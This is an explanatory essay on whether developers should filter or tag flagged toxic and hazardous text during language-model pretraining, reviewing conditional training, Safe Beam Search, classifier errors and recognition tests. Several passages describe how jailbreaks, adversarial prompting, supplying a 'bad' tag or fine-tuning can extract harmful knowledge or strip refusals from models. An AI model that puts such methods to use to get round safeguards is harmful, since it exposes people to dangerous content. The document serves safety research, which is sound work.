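# Keeping Flagged Training Text: Recognition, Refusal and Later Alignment Against the Security Cost

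## What is at stake in keeping flagged training text

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous corpus, most of it from the web. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, which usually uses far less text, the developer fine-tunes the model on example answers, or rewards it for answers that people or grading programs prefer, until it behaves like an assistant and declines certain requests. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and post-training mainly changes how the model uses it.

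Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text from the web, including text its developer doesn't want it to repeat. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out that models learn to reproduce falsehoods, offensive comments, personal data and buggy code. Developers also worry about a much smaller body of text because the information in it, such as how a virus might spread more easily, could help someone do serious harm.

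Training sets can contain trillions of tokens, too many for people to read, so developers use software to find such text. The software uses either a word list or a classifier, a smaller model that scores each passage for harmfulness. Flagged text is whatever the list or the classifier marks. For example, in *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored web text with Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments, and counted a passage as toxic when its score was a probability above one half. The cutoff is a choice, and some flags are mistaken. Gehman and colleagues warn that detectors of this kind overestimate toxicity in text that merely mentions a minority identity, partly because they rely so heavily on individual words.

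The developer can ignore the flags and train on everything, filter out the flagged text before pretraining, or keep the text and add a tag, a special token or short phrase that marks it as harmful or acceptable. Filtering usually removes whole documents, but Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

Korbak and colleagues write these options as variants of one training objective. Ordinary pretraining maximizes the sum of log π(x) over all documents x, where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. Filtering sets that term to zero for a flagged document, so the model learns nothing from it. Tagging, in its simplest form, replaces the term with log π(c, x), where c is the tag. Since log π(c, x) = log π(c) + log π(x | c), the model learns how probable the document is given its tag. When the model is used, the developer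 supplies the tag for acceptable text, and the model continues with text of that kind. This method is usually called conditional training.

Keeping flagged text and tagging it are separate decisions. A developer can keep the text without tagging it, and much of the research compares this approach with deletion. Such comparisons can show how exposure to harmful text affects a model, but not what tagging adds.

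### The argument for keeping it

The case for keeping flagged text, with a tag, rests on four premises:

1. A model learns to recognize harmful content by exposure to it.
2. Refusing harmful requests and moderating other people's text both depend on recognition.
3. Post-training works better on a concept that the model already represents well.
4. A tag preserves the exposure while discouraging the model from imitating what it has read.

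Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that deleting toxic text makes the training data less diverse and leaves the model with an incomplete picture of the world. They add that people often give offense unintentionally because they don't know the many ways a remark can be toxic, and that a model might do the same. This is plausible, but it is easy to overstate how much toxic text a model needs, because it can also learn about harmful things from descriptions of them, such as news reports, court records, moderation policies and histories of weapons programs. Few of these would teach anyone to carry out the harm. So the useful question is what sort of text a model needs to see to recognize harm, and how much of it.

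Recognizing harmful text matters mostly for refusing the right things. A model that can't tell a fraudulent email from a newsletter has no good basis for refusing to write the fraudulent one. It can still refuse on crude cues, but a model that declines everything that mentions a virus is safe but useless to a nurse. A separate classifier can also do the recognizing by screening requests and answers, and it can learn from text that the main model never saw.

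The premise about post-training has a more technical argument behind it. On a common view of how these networks work, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and it has many more concepts than dimensions, so directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

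Here v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. They argue that a concept that rarely appears in the training data is likely to share its direction with unrelated concepts. A developer who then pushes the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from those concepts, which harms its general ability. Training on more toxic text should give toxicity its own direction, so that the developer can push against it with less harm to general ability. They also observe that alignment methods tend to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text and leave them intact. If those mechanisms will remain anyway, they reason, it is better to make them easy to find.

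The premise about tags comes from Korbak and colleagues, who want the model to learn from undesirable text while guiding it not to imitate that text when it is used. They reason that deleting the text reduces the model's capability, and that teaching bad behavior first and training it away later is a poor plan because it is hard to make large models forget. Someone could accept the other premises, about exposure, refusal and representation, and still see no need for tags. Li and colleagues themselves mixed text from the forum 4chan into their training data without labels and relied on later steering to deal with the consequences.

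### What "recognition" can mean

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "recognition", which covers at least four abilities of increasing difficulty.

The easiest form of recognition is identifying a text's topic, such as pathogens, which can be done with a word list. The filter for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) starts with such a list and passes a document on for closer inspection only if it contains enough of the listed terms.

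Harmful intent is harder to recognize because it concerns the person asking as much as the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. To recognize it, the model needs to understand people, and expertise in weapons would help little.

Another task is separating dangerous from benign items within a topic. Two virology papers may share nearly all their vocabulary even though only one would help someone build a weapon. To make this distinction, the second stage of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* uses a classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained on expert-labeled biology documents, both hazardous and ordinary, along with general text. Anthropic faced the same problem in a released product. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes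 how the company retrained a classifier to let through a wider range of benign requests while still catching harmful and dual-use research content.

The hardest ability is judging whether the procedure in a dangerous text would work. Some biology tests come close to measuring this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses several, on molecular biology, virology and human pathogens, in which the model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.

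These differences matter because the premises do not need all four abilities. To decline a request for a more contagious virus, a model has to recognize the topic and the purpose, but it does not have to know whether the proposed method would work. A forum moderator can likewise remove a bomb recipe without checking the chemistry. Distinguishing a risky protocol from a routine one probably takes some knowledge of biology, and how much is an open empirical question. The most demanding ability, telling a working protocol from a broken one, is both useful and dangerous, because a model that has it can also tell an attacker what to fix. Evidence that exposure to harmful text improves one of these abilities is therefore only weak evidence that it improves the others.

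### The security objection

The objection to tagging is that somebody may still extract what the model has learned, because a tag changes what the model tends to write but leaves the knowledge in its parameters. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to conditional training in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which describes experiments at Anthropic on weapons-related text. They argue that conditional training still trains the model to acquire the harmful knowledge, which a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) may then elicit.

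Companies add safeguards such as refusal training and classifiers after pretraining. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes joint work with the research company AE Studio, says that these guard against dangerous outputs but do not change the knowledge stored in the model. A determined attacker can therefore keep trying to extract that knowledge.

How bad this is depends a lot on who holds the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen requests, watch for attacks and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, loses these controls on release and can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues call outsiders' ability to modify such models arbitrarily the defining challenge for their safety. If a little fine-tuning removes the refusals, an attacker doesn't need a clever prompt.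 If the developer filtered out the flagged text, the attacker must teach the model the subject, and researchers measure the protection by how much further training this takes, which they call the recovery cost.

The objection applies only if the retained text holds something worth extracting and deleting it would have left the model without that material. A capable model might work out some of what was deleted from general science, or look it up if it has a search tool. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

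### Harmful language and hazardous knowledge

Whether the text holds anything worth extracting depends mostly on the kind of harm, and "harmful text" covers two very different kinds.

The harm in toxic language comes from the output itself, when the model shows it to someone. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, adopt the definition behind Perspective API: rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. They note that such judgments are subjective and vary with the rater, the rater's culture and the context. A user who extracts an insult from the model gets only something they could have written unaided. Knowing what slurs mean is harmless in itself, and every human moderator has that knowledge.

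With dual-use biology, the knowledge itself is dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or a malicious actor design a deadly pathogen. Text containing this knowledge is polite and technical, so a toxicity classifier would not flag it. It causes harm only if the information is correct and someone later uses it in a laboratory.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish propensities from knowledge. Propensities, such as toxicity and a readiness to comply with harmful requests, don't require precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small subset of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes needs exposure to harmful behavior to resist it, but that this is true only for propensities. They offer the idea as speculation, to reconcile experiments that seemed to disagree. It fits the expected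 effects of deletion, since removing a few thousand specialist documents might well remove a specialist fact, but a model can still form an insult from ordinary words.

The distinction between propensity and knowledge is harder to apply when the propensity concerns knowledge, as refusing to help with a biological weapon does. The developer would like the model to recognize and decline such a request while being unable to fulfil it. This is harder to achieve to the extent that the premises about exposure are true of biology.

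Mistaken deletions also cause different losses. Over-filtering for toxicity tends to remove harmless text by and about marginalized groups, a recurring concern in the work of Welbl and colleagues, while over-filtering biology removes science that doctors and researchers use.

### What developers do now

Some filtering of training text is standard. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, describes the established steps, which use a mix of simple rules and trained classifiers to remove duplicates, personal information, and sites with unsafe, adult or low-quality content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, reports that they most often target hateful or toxic language and explicit sexual content. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists filters for pornographic and violent material and for content that breaks laws on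 child sexual abuse material.

Filters for hazardous knowledge are a newer addition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI removed certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data during pretraining of its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Tagging also has some precedent. Chen and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 as a model trained with tagging tokens.

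Outsiders can't learn much about how developers filter training text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions safety filtering in general terms. For illegal content, it names keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. It doesn't explain how the company treats legal but hazardous text. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, attributes such silence to competition and worries about copyright.

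Reflection AI described Beam, an open-weight model, in November 2026. The company removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal information from the training corpus, but left filters for individual harms to future models. Beam therefore relies on post-training to refuse bioweapons requests. In that stage, the company used example answers and reinforcement learning across every category of harm in its policy. Reflection AI defends the release on grounds of marginal risk, judging that Beam does not materially expand the threat beyond what comparable open-weight models already pose. Anyone who downloads Beam can still try to remove the refusals with further training.

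## How flagged text is tagged and used in training

Filtering and tagging both require a developer to score the text and pick a cutoff. Tagging also requires deciding how much text each tag covers, where the tag goes, whether the model should learn to predict the tag, and what to add to the prompt when someone uses the model. Published methods differ on all of these points.

Most of what outsiders know about these tags, also called control tokens, comes from small research models. Google reported using Perspective API to choose the tags for PaLM 2, but *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, says Google did not report the score cutoff or the unit of text it scored.

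### Scoring the text

A classifier works best on text similar in kind and length to the text it learned from. Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier that Korbak and colleagues used, learned mainly from online comments, so they split each document into sentences and scored each sentence separately. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) cut the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each sample, for a different reason. Perspective API accepts about 4,000 tokens at once, but language models typically trained on sequences of 1,024 or 2,048, so a document's score could be wrong for the piece that the model saw.

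About 4% of these samples scored 0.5 or more, and 74% scored below 0.2. In one collection of books, 18% of the samples were toxic, compared with fewer than 1% of those from Wikipedia, GitHub or medical abstracts. Toxicity classifiers overlook dangerous biology, which is likely to appear in medical abstracts.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 with two systems: a general language model following a written rubric and a small classifier trained on labeled examples. They took the higher score so that they would miss as little harmful text as possible. This catches harmful passages that one system misses, but it also flags harmless passages that either system scores too high.

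Scoring text with a small classifier takes fairly little compute. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used about 579 GPU-hours to run the classifier released by Maini and colleagues over a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens. Pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion of those tokens took about 6,300 GPU-hours. Scoring would take an even smaller share for a larger model, because pretraining compute grows with model size and scoring compute doesn't.

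### Choosing a cutoff and a unit

When a developer filters text, the cutoff determines how much is left. Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of a web corpus when they removed documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 57% with a cutoff of 0.1, and 22% with a cutoff of 0.05. A developer who tags text instead keeps all of it at any cutoff, so they can set a strict one. Korbak and colleagues tagged a sentence as bad if Detoxify gave it a toxicity probability above roughly 0.00056. This cutoff was so low that the bad tag probably covered many sentences that nobody would call toxic, and the good tag was limited to sentences that were almost certainly clean.

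Prabhumoye and colleagues tagged samples scoring 0.5 or above as toxic and those scoring below 0.1 as non-toxic. They left samples in between untagged, whereas a single cutoff would have forced a label onto these doubtful cases.

The amount of text each tag covers matters because harmful documents contain many harmless sentences, and a tag at the start of a document marks them all as bad. Earlier work on control tokens mostly tagged whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better when they put one before every sentence, or before every line of code. Prabhumoye and colleagues likewise got an 11% larger reduction in toxic output from labeling samples than from labeling whole documents.

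### Conditional training beside filtering

With these choices made, the objectives can be written out in full. Let a document x consist of segments x¹, …, xⁿ (sentences, say), and let R(xⁱ) be the score of segment i, with higher scores for better text. For toxicity, R is minus the probability that the segment is toxic. The filtering objective of Korbak and colleagues is

L_filter(x) = log π(x) if the average of R over the document's segments is above t, and 0 otherwise.

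Their conditional objective is

Conditional training puts a tag cⁱ before each segment xⁱ of a training text. The tag is good if the segment's score R(xⁱ) is at least the threshold t, and bad otherwise. Training then maximizes the log-likelihood that the model π assigns to the tags and segments together, L_cond(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ).

As with a single tag, the log-likelihood splits into two kinds of term. The first, log π(cⁱ | everything before it), trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The second, log π(xⁱ | cⁱ, everything before it), trains it to write a sentence that matches the tag, including a harmful one when the tag marks it as bad.

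In the toxicity experiments, Korbak and colleagues began each generation with the good tag and then set the probability of both tags to zero, so that the model could not write a bad tag partway through and continue with toxic text. In training, they left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability, perhaps because the model would otherwise have seen almost no untagged text.

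This 2023 comparison of training methods is the starting point for most later work, but it is small. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. The methods were conditional training, filtering, one that penalizes the model for predicting bad text, and two that weight text by its score. The filtered models made several passes over the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

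They then had each model write 4,096 passages without a prompt and scored the results with Detoxify. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, a drop of more than 90%. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted content on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style. Its weakness was general ability, which Korbak and colleagues measured by how far each model's predictions departed from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. By this measure, filtering did more damage than any other method on personal information and code, but it did not stand out on toxicity. There, however, the filtered model was worse than the ordinary one at guessing the last word of a passage, while the conditional model was slightly better.

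Another language model tested the models over ten rounds by writing prompts designed to provoke offensive replies, with each round building on the prompts that had worked best. The worst prompt found for the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, while the worst found for the conditional model averaged 0.16. Toxicity scores for all the models were still rising after ten rounds, so an attacker who kept going would presumably have provoked more toxic replies.

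The toxicity scores measure only what the models write, and they support the premise that a tag discourages imitation. After fine-tuning, the models also took standard language tests, on tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase, and the conditional models scored closest to the ordinary ones. This is decent evidence that tagging does little harm to a small model's general grasp of language. The experiment did not test whether the models could identify toxic text, so it leaves open whether a tagged model recognizes harm better than a filtered one.

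### Prefixes in plain words, and web addresses

A tag can be ordinary text instead of a special token. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried two kinds. One was a score, with "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" before clean ones. The number in the tag is less precise than it looks, because a sample that scored 0.8 was also tagged 0.5. The other kind was an instruction, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:", chosen at random from a few wordings.

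They left some samples in each group unlabeled so that the model would also learn from text in its usual form. The instruction method added a prefix to 90% of toxic samples and 90% of clean ones. Because most of the corpus fell between the two cutoffs, about 65% of all samples went into training unchanged. With the score method, which labeled only half of the clean samples, about 79% did.

The researchers tested models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the prompt set of Gehman and colleagues. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt and measured the probability that at least one was toxic. Compared with ordinary training, filtering cut this probability by 17%, and the instruction method cut it by 61%, to 0.14. This was a fair test of filtering because the researchers replaced the deleted 4% of samples with clean text instead of training on less data.

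The gain depended heavily on the prefix. Without it, the same models' reduction in toxicity was 54 percentage points smaller for the instruction method and 43 points smaller for the score method. So labeled exposure made the models responsive to a request for non-toxic text, which the developer has to make every time, but didn't make them much less toxic without that request.

A web page's address can also serve as a ready-made label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name of the source, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each training document. Their main aim was efficiency, and a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test performance of an ordinary one while using 33% less data. They could also steer the model by putting an address before the prompt, and its text was less toxic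 when that address was en.wikipedia.org. This also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, which had presumably seen web addresses in its training text, but the effect was stronger in the model trained with domain names before its documents.

The researchers also invented a suitable address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com for a science quiz, and average accuracy rose by half a point. An address from the forum 4chan lowered accuracy on four question-answering tests by 0.6 to 2.9 points.

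A model that always sees a label during training comes to rely on it. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on documents with addresses and then tested it without them, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. They fixed this by dropping the addresses for the last 10% of training. They also excluded the addresses from the training loss, so the model learned to use them but not to predict them. In the conditional objective above, this keeps the second kind of term and drops the first. That is harmless if the developer will always supply the label, but it rules out methods in which the model estimates whether a tag is coming.

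Tagging text by its web address is also a crude way to identify harm. It doesn't require a classifier, but it gives every post on a forum the same label, whether the post is a threat or a recipe.

### A warning inside the text

When their scoring marks a segment as unsafe, Maini and colleagues insert a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions throughout the segment rather than as a prefix. The inserted tokens amount to 5% of the segment's length. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. They add no tag of any kind to safe text. They also included some tagged examples in post-training so that the model would keep interpreting the tag correctly.

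Since there is no good tag to put before the prompt, the developer needs another way to steer. Maini and colleagues use the model's own expectation of the tag. Suppose the model has learned the pattern perfectly. In text that it is sure is unsafe, it should give the tag a probability of about 0.05 as the next token, and in text that it is sure is safe, about zero. In between,

P(next token is the tag) ≈ 0.05 × P(this text is unsafe).

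The model's prediction of the tag is therefore a running estimate of how harmful the text is, and one could use it as a classifier. Safe Beam Search uses this estimate to choose among continuations.

Ordinary beam search generates text by keeping a few candidate continuations at once. At each step, it extends every candidate by one token in several ways and keeps the most likely results. Before making that selection, Safe Beam Search computes the probability that the next token after each extended candidate would be the harmfulness tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability and keeps the most likely of the rest.

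Here is one step with invented numbers. The prompt is "The new neighbor is", the search keeps two candidates at a time, and it has so far kept "a" (probability 0.5) and "so" (probability 0.3). It extends each in three ways:

| Continuation | Probability of the continuation | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a complete | 0.20 | 0.030 | dropped for tag risk |
| so stupid | 0.15 | 0.040 | dropped for tag risk |
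| a retired | 0.10 | 0.002 | kept |
| so friendly | 0.09 | 0.001 | kept |
| a nurse | 0.05 | 0.001 | dropped as less likely |
| so loud | 0.03 | 0.010 | dropped for tag risk |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "a complete" and "so stupid". The words "a complete" are harmless so far, but the model predicts an insult after them, so looking one token ahead lets the search avoid that path early.

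One limitation is that the search always drops half the candidates, however safe or unsafe they are. In the example, it drops "so loud", although that is a fair thing to say about a neighbor. If all six continuations had been vicious, it would still have kept three. Safe Beam Search can prefer less harmful options, but no level of risk makes it stop. It also needs more computation, because the model processes six candidates at this step where ordinary beam search would process two.

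In theory, the warning signal might fade as an answer gets longer. If unsafe training text carries a tag at about one position in 20, then 100 tokens of unsafe text should contain no tag less than 1% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100 is about 0.006). A model that has learned this pattern should treat a long stretch of untagged text as strong evidence that the text is safe, and the text it writes in use is normally untagged. The search can still work with a faint signal as long as the order is right, because it compares candidates only with each other. Maini and colleagues report much lower attack success rates for the whole package, but it also includes rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, so the reduction may not come from the tags.

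### What the tag leaves in the model

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple way to see what conditioning does. Suppose each piece of text has a hidden label f, such as good or bad. An ordinary model has to infer the label from the text so far, and its prediction for the next token is a mixture:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ_f p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far).

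The second factor is the model's guess about what kind of text it is continuing, and whoever writes the prompt controls it. A few abusive sentences are enough to make the model predict more abuse. When the developer supplies the label, it replaces the guess, and the model uses only its predictions for good text.

A model trained with tags can still produce bad text when someone supplies the bad tag, or supplies no tag but writes a prompt that implies it. Maini and colleagues criticize post-training on the grounds that "alignment is *not* unlearning", but the same criticism applies to their own tag. Tagging may make harmful text somewhat easier to elicit, because the model has learned a label for it.

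A company that hosts the model can strip tags from users' messages, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can write any tag they like or skip Safe Beam Search.

A prompt can counteract even the right tag, because the tag is one token in the same stream as the user's text. Castillo and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the labels a separate channel. In their model of about 3 billion parameters, a separate network processes the labels, and the part that generates text can draw on that network but can't alter it. They also replaced the single good-or-bad label with 844 labels for features of the text, derived from another model's internal activations. They reasoned that a developer who picks a few labels in advance and later needs a different one would have to start pretraining again.

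They tested this by steering models toward various concepts while an attacker added text to the prompt to undo the steering. Under one automated attack, their model kept about 90% of the steering effect, while two ordinary models steered by instructions in the prompt kept 26% and 19%. The test used general concepts rather than harmful requests, so the result is only suggestive for safety. However, attacks that directly changed the model's internal activations weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods. The separate channel also wouldn't be much of a barrier in an open-weight model, since the attacker would control it too.

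Richer labels also take more computing to produce. Castillo and colleagues used 5–10% of their computing budget for labeling, and the share was that low only because they reused a small dataset for nearly ten passes. They estimate that labeling enough text to train without repeating any would take about half as much computing as the pretraining run.

### Labeling errors

A model trained on tagged text learns what the classifier flags, which may be quite different from what is harmful. Minder and colleagues checked the classifier released by Maini and colleagues by having a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore a sample of flagged documents. Of 975 documents the classifier had put in the most severe category, Opus put about 2.7% in the same category and rated 61% benign. Typical mistakes included web domain ownership records, pages stuffed with search keywords, source code, and safety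 data sheets for handling chemicals. Opus also lowered the scores of 85% of the "moderate" documents and 98% of the "significant" ones.

The stronger model may also make errors, but not enough to make these figures acceptable. A developer who tagged text with this classifier alone would teach a model to steer away from things like safety data sheets. Minder and colleagues accepted the false alarms because they used the scores to decide where to insert short ethical reflections, and a needless reflection on harmless text does little damage. They did not measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

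Toxicity is especially hard to detect in old text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with public-domain books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. A toxicity classifier built for modern web text gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and put too much weight on words like "army" and "fear". Word lists were no better. For example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or other animal in one set of historical newspapers. The researchers trained their own classifier and proposed keeping mildly toxic texts, tagged with a content warning in plain words, and rewriting the worst ones.

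*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, from June 2026, is a broader audit. It tested four pretraining filters (two word lists and two trained classifiers) and three guardrail models (classifiers that screen prompts and answers when a model is in use) on web sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. The list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% for cisgender people, and 61% for women, compared with 47% for men. All three guardrail models also flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than those about men. The percentages are so high because this part of the audit covered only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. They show which groups a system flags more within that set, but don't measure how often it flags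 an ordinary sentence about a woman.

The systems also disagreed with one another. The two guardrail models that agreed most had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while the third scored only 0.30 and 0.34 against them. Three of the four filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. The choice of classifier therefore largely determines which sentences count as harmful. The filters also appear to have missed some harmful text, since one guardrail model classified 2,948 of the sentences that all four had passed as toxic or demeaning.

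Two annotators then read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One of the trained filters, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. These percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for the whole web, because the audit deliberately sampled cases on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators, both linguistics students, sometimes disagreed too. The annotators were also asked about removal, and someone might well want to keep a sentence but still give it a warning tag, so the finding is stronger evidence against deleting flagged text than against tagging it.

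If a medical page about warts is mistakenly tagged as unacceptable, a model trained on it still learns the information about warts. But it also learns to treat similar medical descriptions as unacceptable, so it may avoid them when asked for acceptable text. By the same reasoning, a classifier that flags sentences about transgender people too often would probably produce a model that avoids writing about them.

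Classifier misses matter more in some schemes than in others. Korbak and colleagues use two tags, so a toxic sentence that the classifier overlooks gets the good tag, and the model learns it as an example of acceptable writing. In the scheme of Maini and colleagues, a missed passage only lacks a warning, as it would in ordinary training.

When a document is scored incorrectly, the error spreads to every copy that receives the same score. Web corpora often contain duplicates, and Minder and colleagues scored each document once and applied the result to all its copies, of which there could be as many as seven. Errors also pass from one model to the next. Arnett and colleagues trained their classifier only on labels from a language model that was oversensitive to any description of violence.

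Tagging errors are hardest to notice when the same classifier is used for evaluation. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify to tag the training text and to grade what the models wrote, and Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective API for both. If the classifier overlooks some form of abuse, the model can learn it under the good tag, repeat it, and still get a clean score. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend the practice by citing earlier work in which Perspective API's scores correlated at 0.97 with human ratings. That is reassuring about toxicity on average, but it can hide consistent mistakes about a small group of people or an unusual kind of text.

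## Testing whether the model still recognizes harmful content

Conditional training gives a model both harmful and acceptable text, with a label on each. This ought to make the model good at telling them apart. If it accurately estimates how probable a passage is under each label, someone can use those probabilities to infer the passage's label.

### From the text back to the tag

The tool for working backward is Bayes' rule. For a passage x and two tags, it can be written in terms of odds:

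P(bad | x) / P(good | x) = [p(x | bad) / p(x | good)] × [P(bad) / P(good)]

The first factor on the right compares how probable the passage is under each tag. A developer can measure it by running the model over the passage twice, once with each tag in front, and adding up the tokens' log-probabilities each time. The second factor, the prior odds, reflects how common harmful text is.

Suppose the natural log-probability of a passage is −40 with the bad tag and −43 with the good tag. The difference is 3, so the passage is e³, or about 20, times as probable under the bad tag. If 5% of text is harmful, the prior odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1.06, or a probability of about 51% that the passage is harmful. The probability is this low because harmless text is 19 times as common as harmful text, which nearly cancels the factor of 20. In a moderation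 queue where half the posts are harmful, the same log-probabilities would give 95%.

An ordinary model trained on the same text without tags learns a blend of acceptable and flagged text. It may well learn to distinguish the two anyway, but it has no label that a developer can switch to measure the distinction. A filtered model learns only what acceptable text looks like. It can still assign a harmful passage low probability, but harmless text that is unlike its training data, such as a poem in Welsh, also gets low probability. If this argument is right, a tagged model should recognize harm best and a filtered model worst, with the untagged model somewhere between.

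The calculation estimates the probability that the developer's classifier would have flagged the passage, so with a cutoff as strict as the one Korbak and colleagues used, a confident "bad" is weak evidence that the passage is harmful. The calculation can also be wrong if the prior doesn't fit the source of the text, as the moderation queue example shows.

Small errors also add up. If the model's log-probability for each token of a 100-token passage is too low by 0.03 under one of the tags, the total error is 3, as large as all the evidence in the example. Errors are more likely under the bad tag when flagged text is rare, because the model has had less of it to learn from. If a passage is harmful in a way the training text never was, both probabilities are unreliable.

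A developer has to extract these numbers from the model. Even when they are accurate, the derivation doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will agree with them when it is asked in plain words whether a comment is abusive. That agreement has to be tested, and most tests so far compare filtered models with untagged ones.

### What toxicity filters cost

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) is usually cited for the claim that filtering harms recognition. They pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on two public corpora. C4 consists of web pages, and the Pile mixes web pages with books, research papers, code and other sources. They scored every document for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a cutoff, which they varied from 0.95, removing only the most toxic documents, to 0.3. On C4 they also tried an inverse filter, which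 removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

They then fine-tuned each model to detect toxic language and tested it on held-out examples from three datasets. Social Bias Frames contains posts labeled by whether they are offensive. ToxiGen contains benign statements and toxic ones aimed at 13 demographic groups. DynaHate contains hate speech created in adversarial rounds to be hard for detectors to classify. They separately measured how often the models produced toxic text. The table gives average changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

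| Corpus and filter | Data kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| C4, cutoff 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| C4, cutoff 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| C4, cutoff 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| C4, cutoff 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Pile, cutoff 0.95 | 99% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| Pile, cutoff 0.7 | 91% | −1.0% | −18.1% |
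| Pile, cutoff 0.5 | 81% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| Pile, cutoff 0.3 | 60% | −2.7% | −31.1% |

In both corpora, each stricter cutoff made the models worse at identifying toxic text, and the inverse filter produced the best score on every detection test. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a developer who mainly wants to detect toxicity should use an inverse filter.

Most of the losses in identification were small. On C4, a cutoff of 0.5 reduced toxic generation by about a third while lowering identification by less than 2%. Only the strictest filter lowered identification much, mostly on DynaHate, where the score on the last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, the same filter lowered the score by less than a point, from 91.1 to 90.2. Someone who read only the table might conclude that it supports moderate filtering.

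Some of the small differences may also be noise. The full results include two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, one listed with the toxicity filters and the other with the text-quality filters. On Social Bias Frames, one score is 91.2 and the other is 93.1. The inverse filter scored 93.2, so its advantage is either 2.0 points or 0.1, depending on the baseline. The steady trend across two corpora is better evidence than any single comparison.

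The content of the removed text seems to matter more than the amount. Having less text to learn from can't fully explain the harm done by a filter that removes 39% of a corpus, because the strictest quality filter removed 54% of C4 and improved identification by 1.8%.

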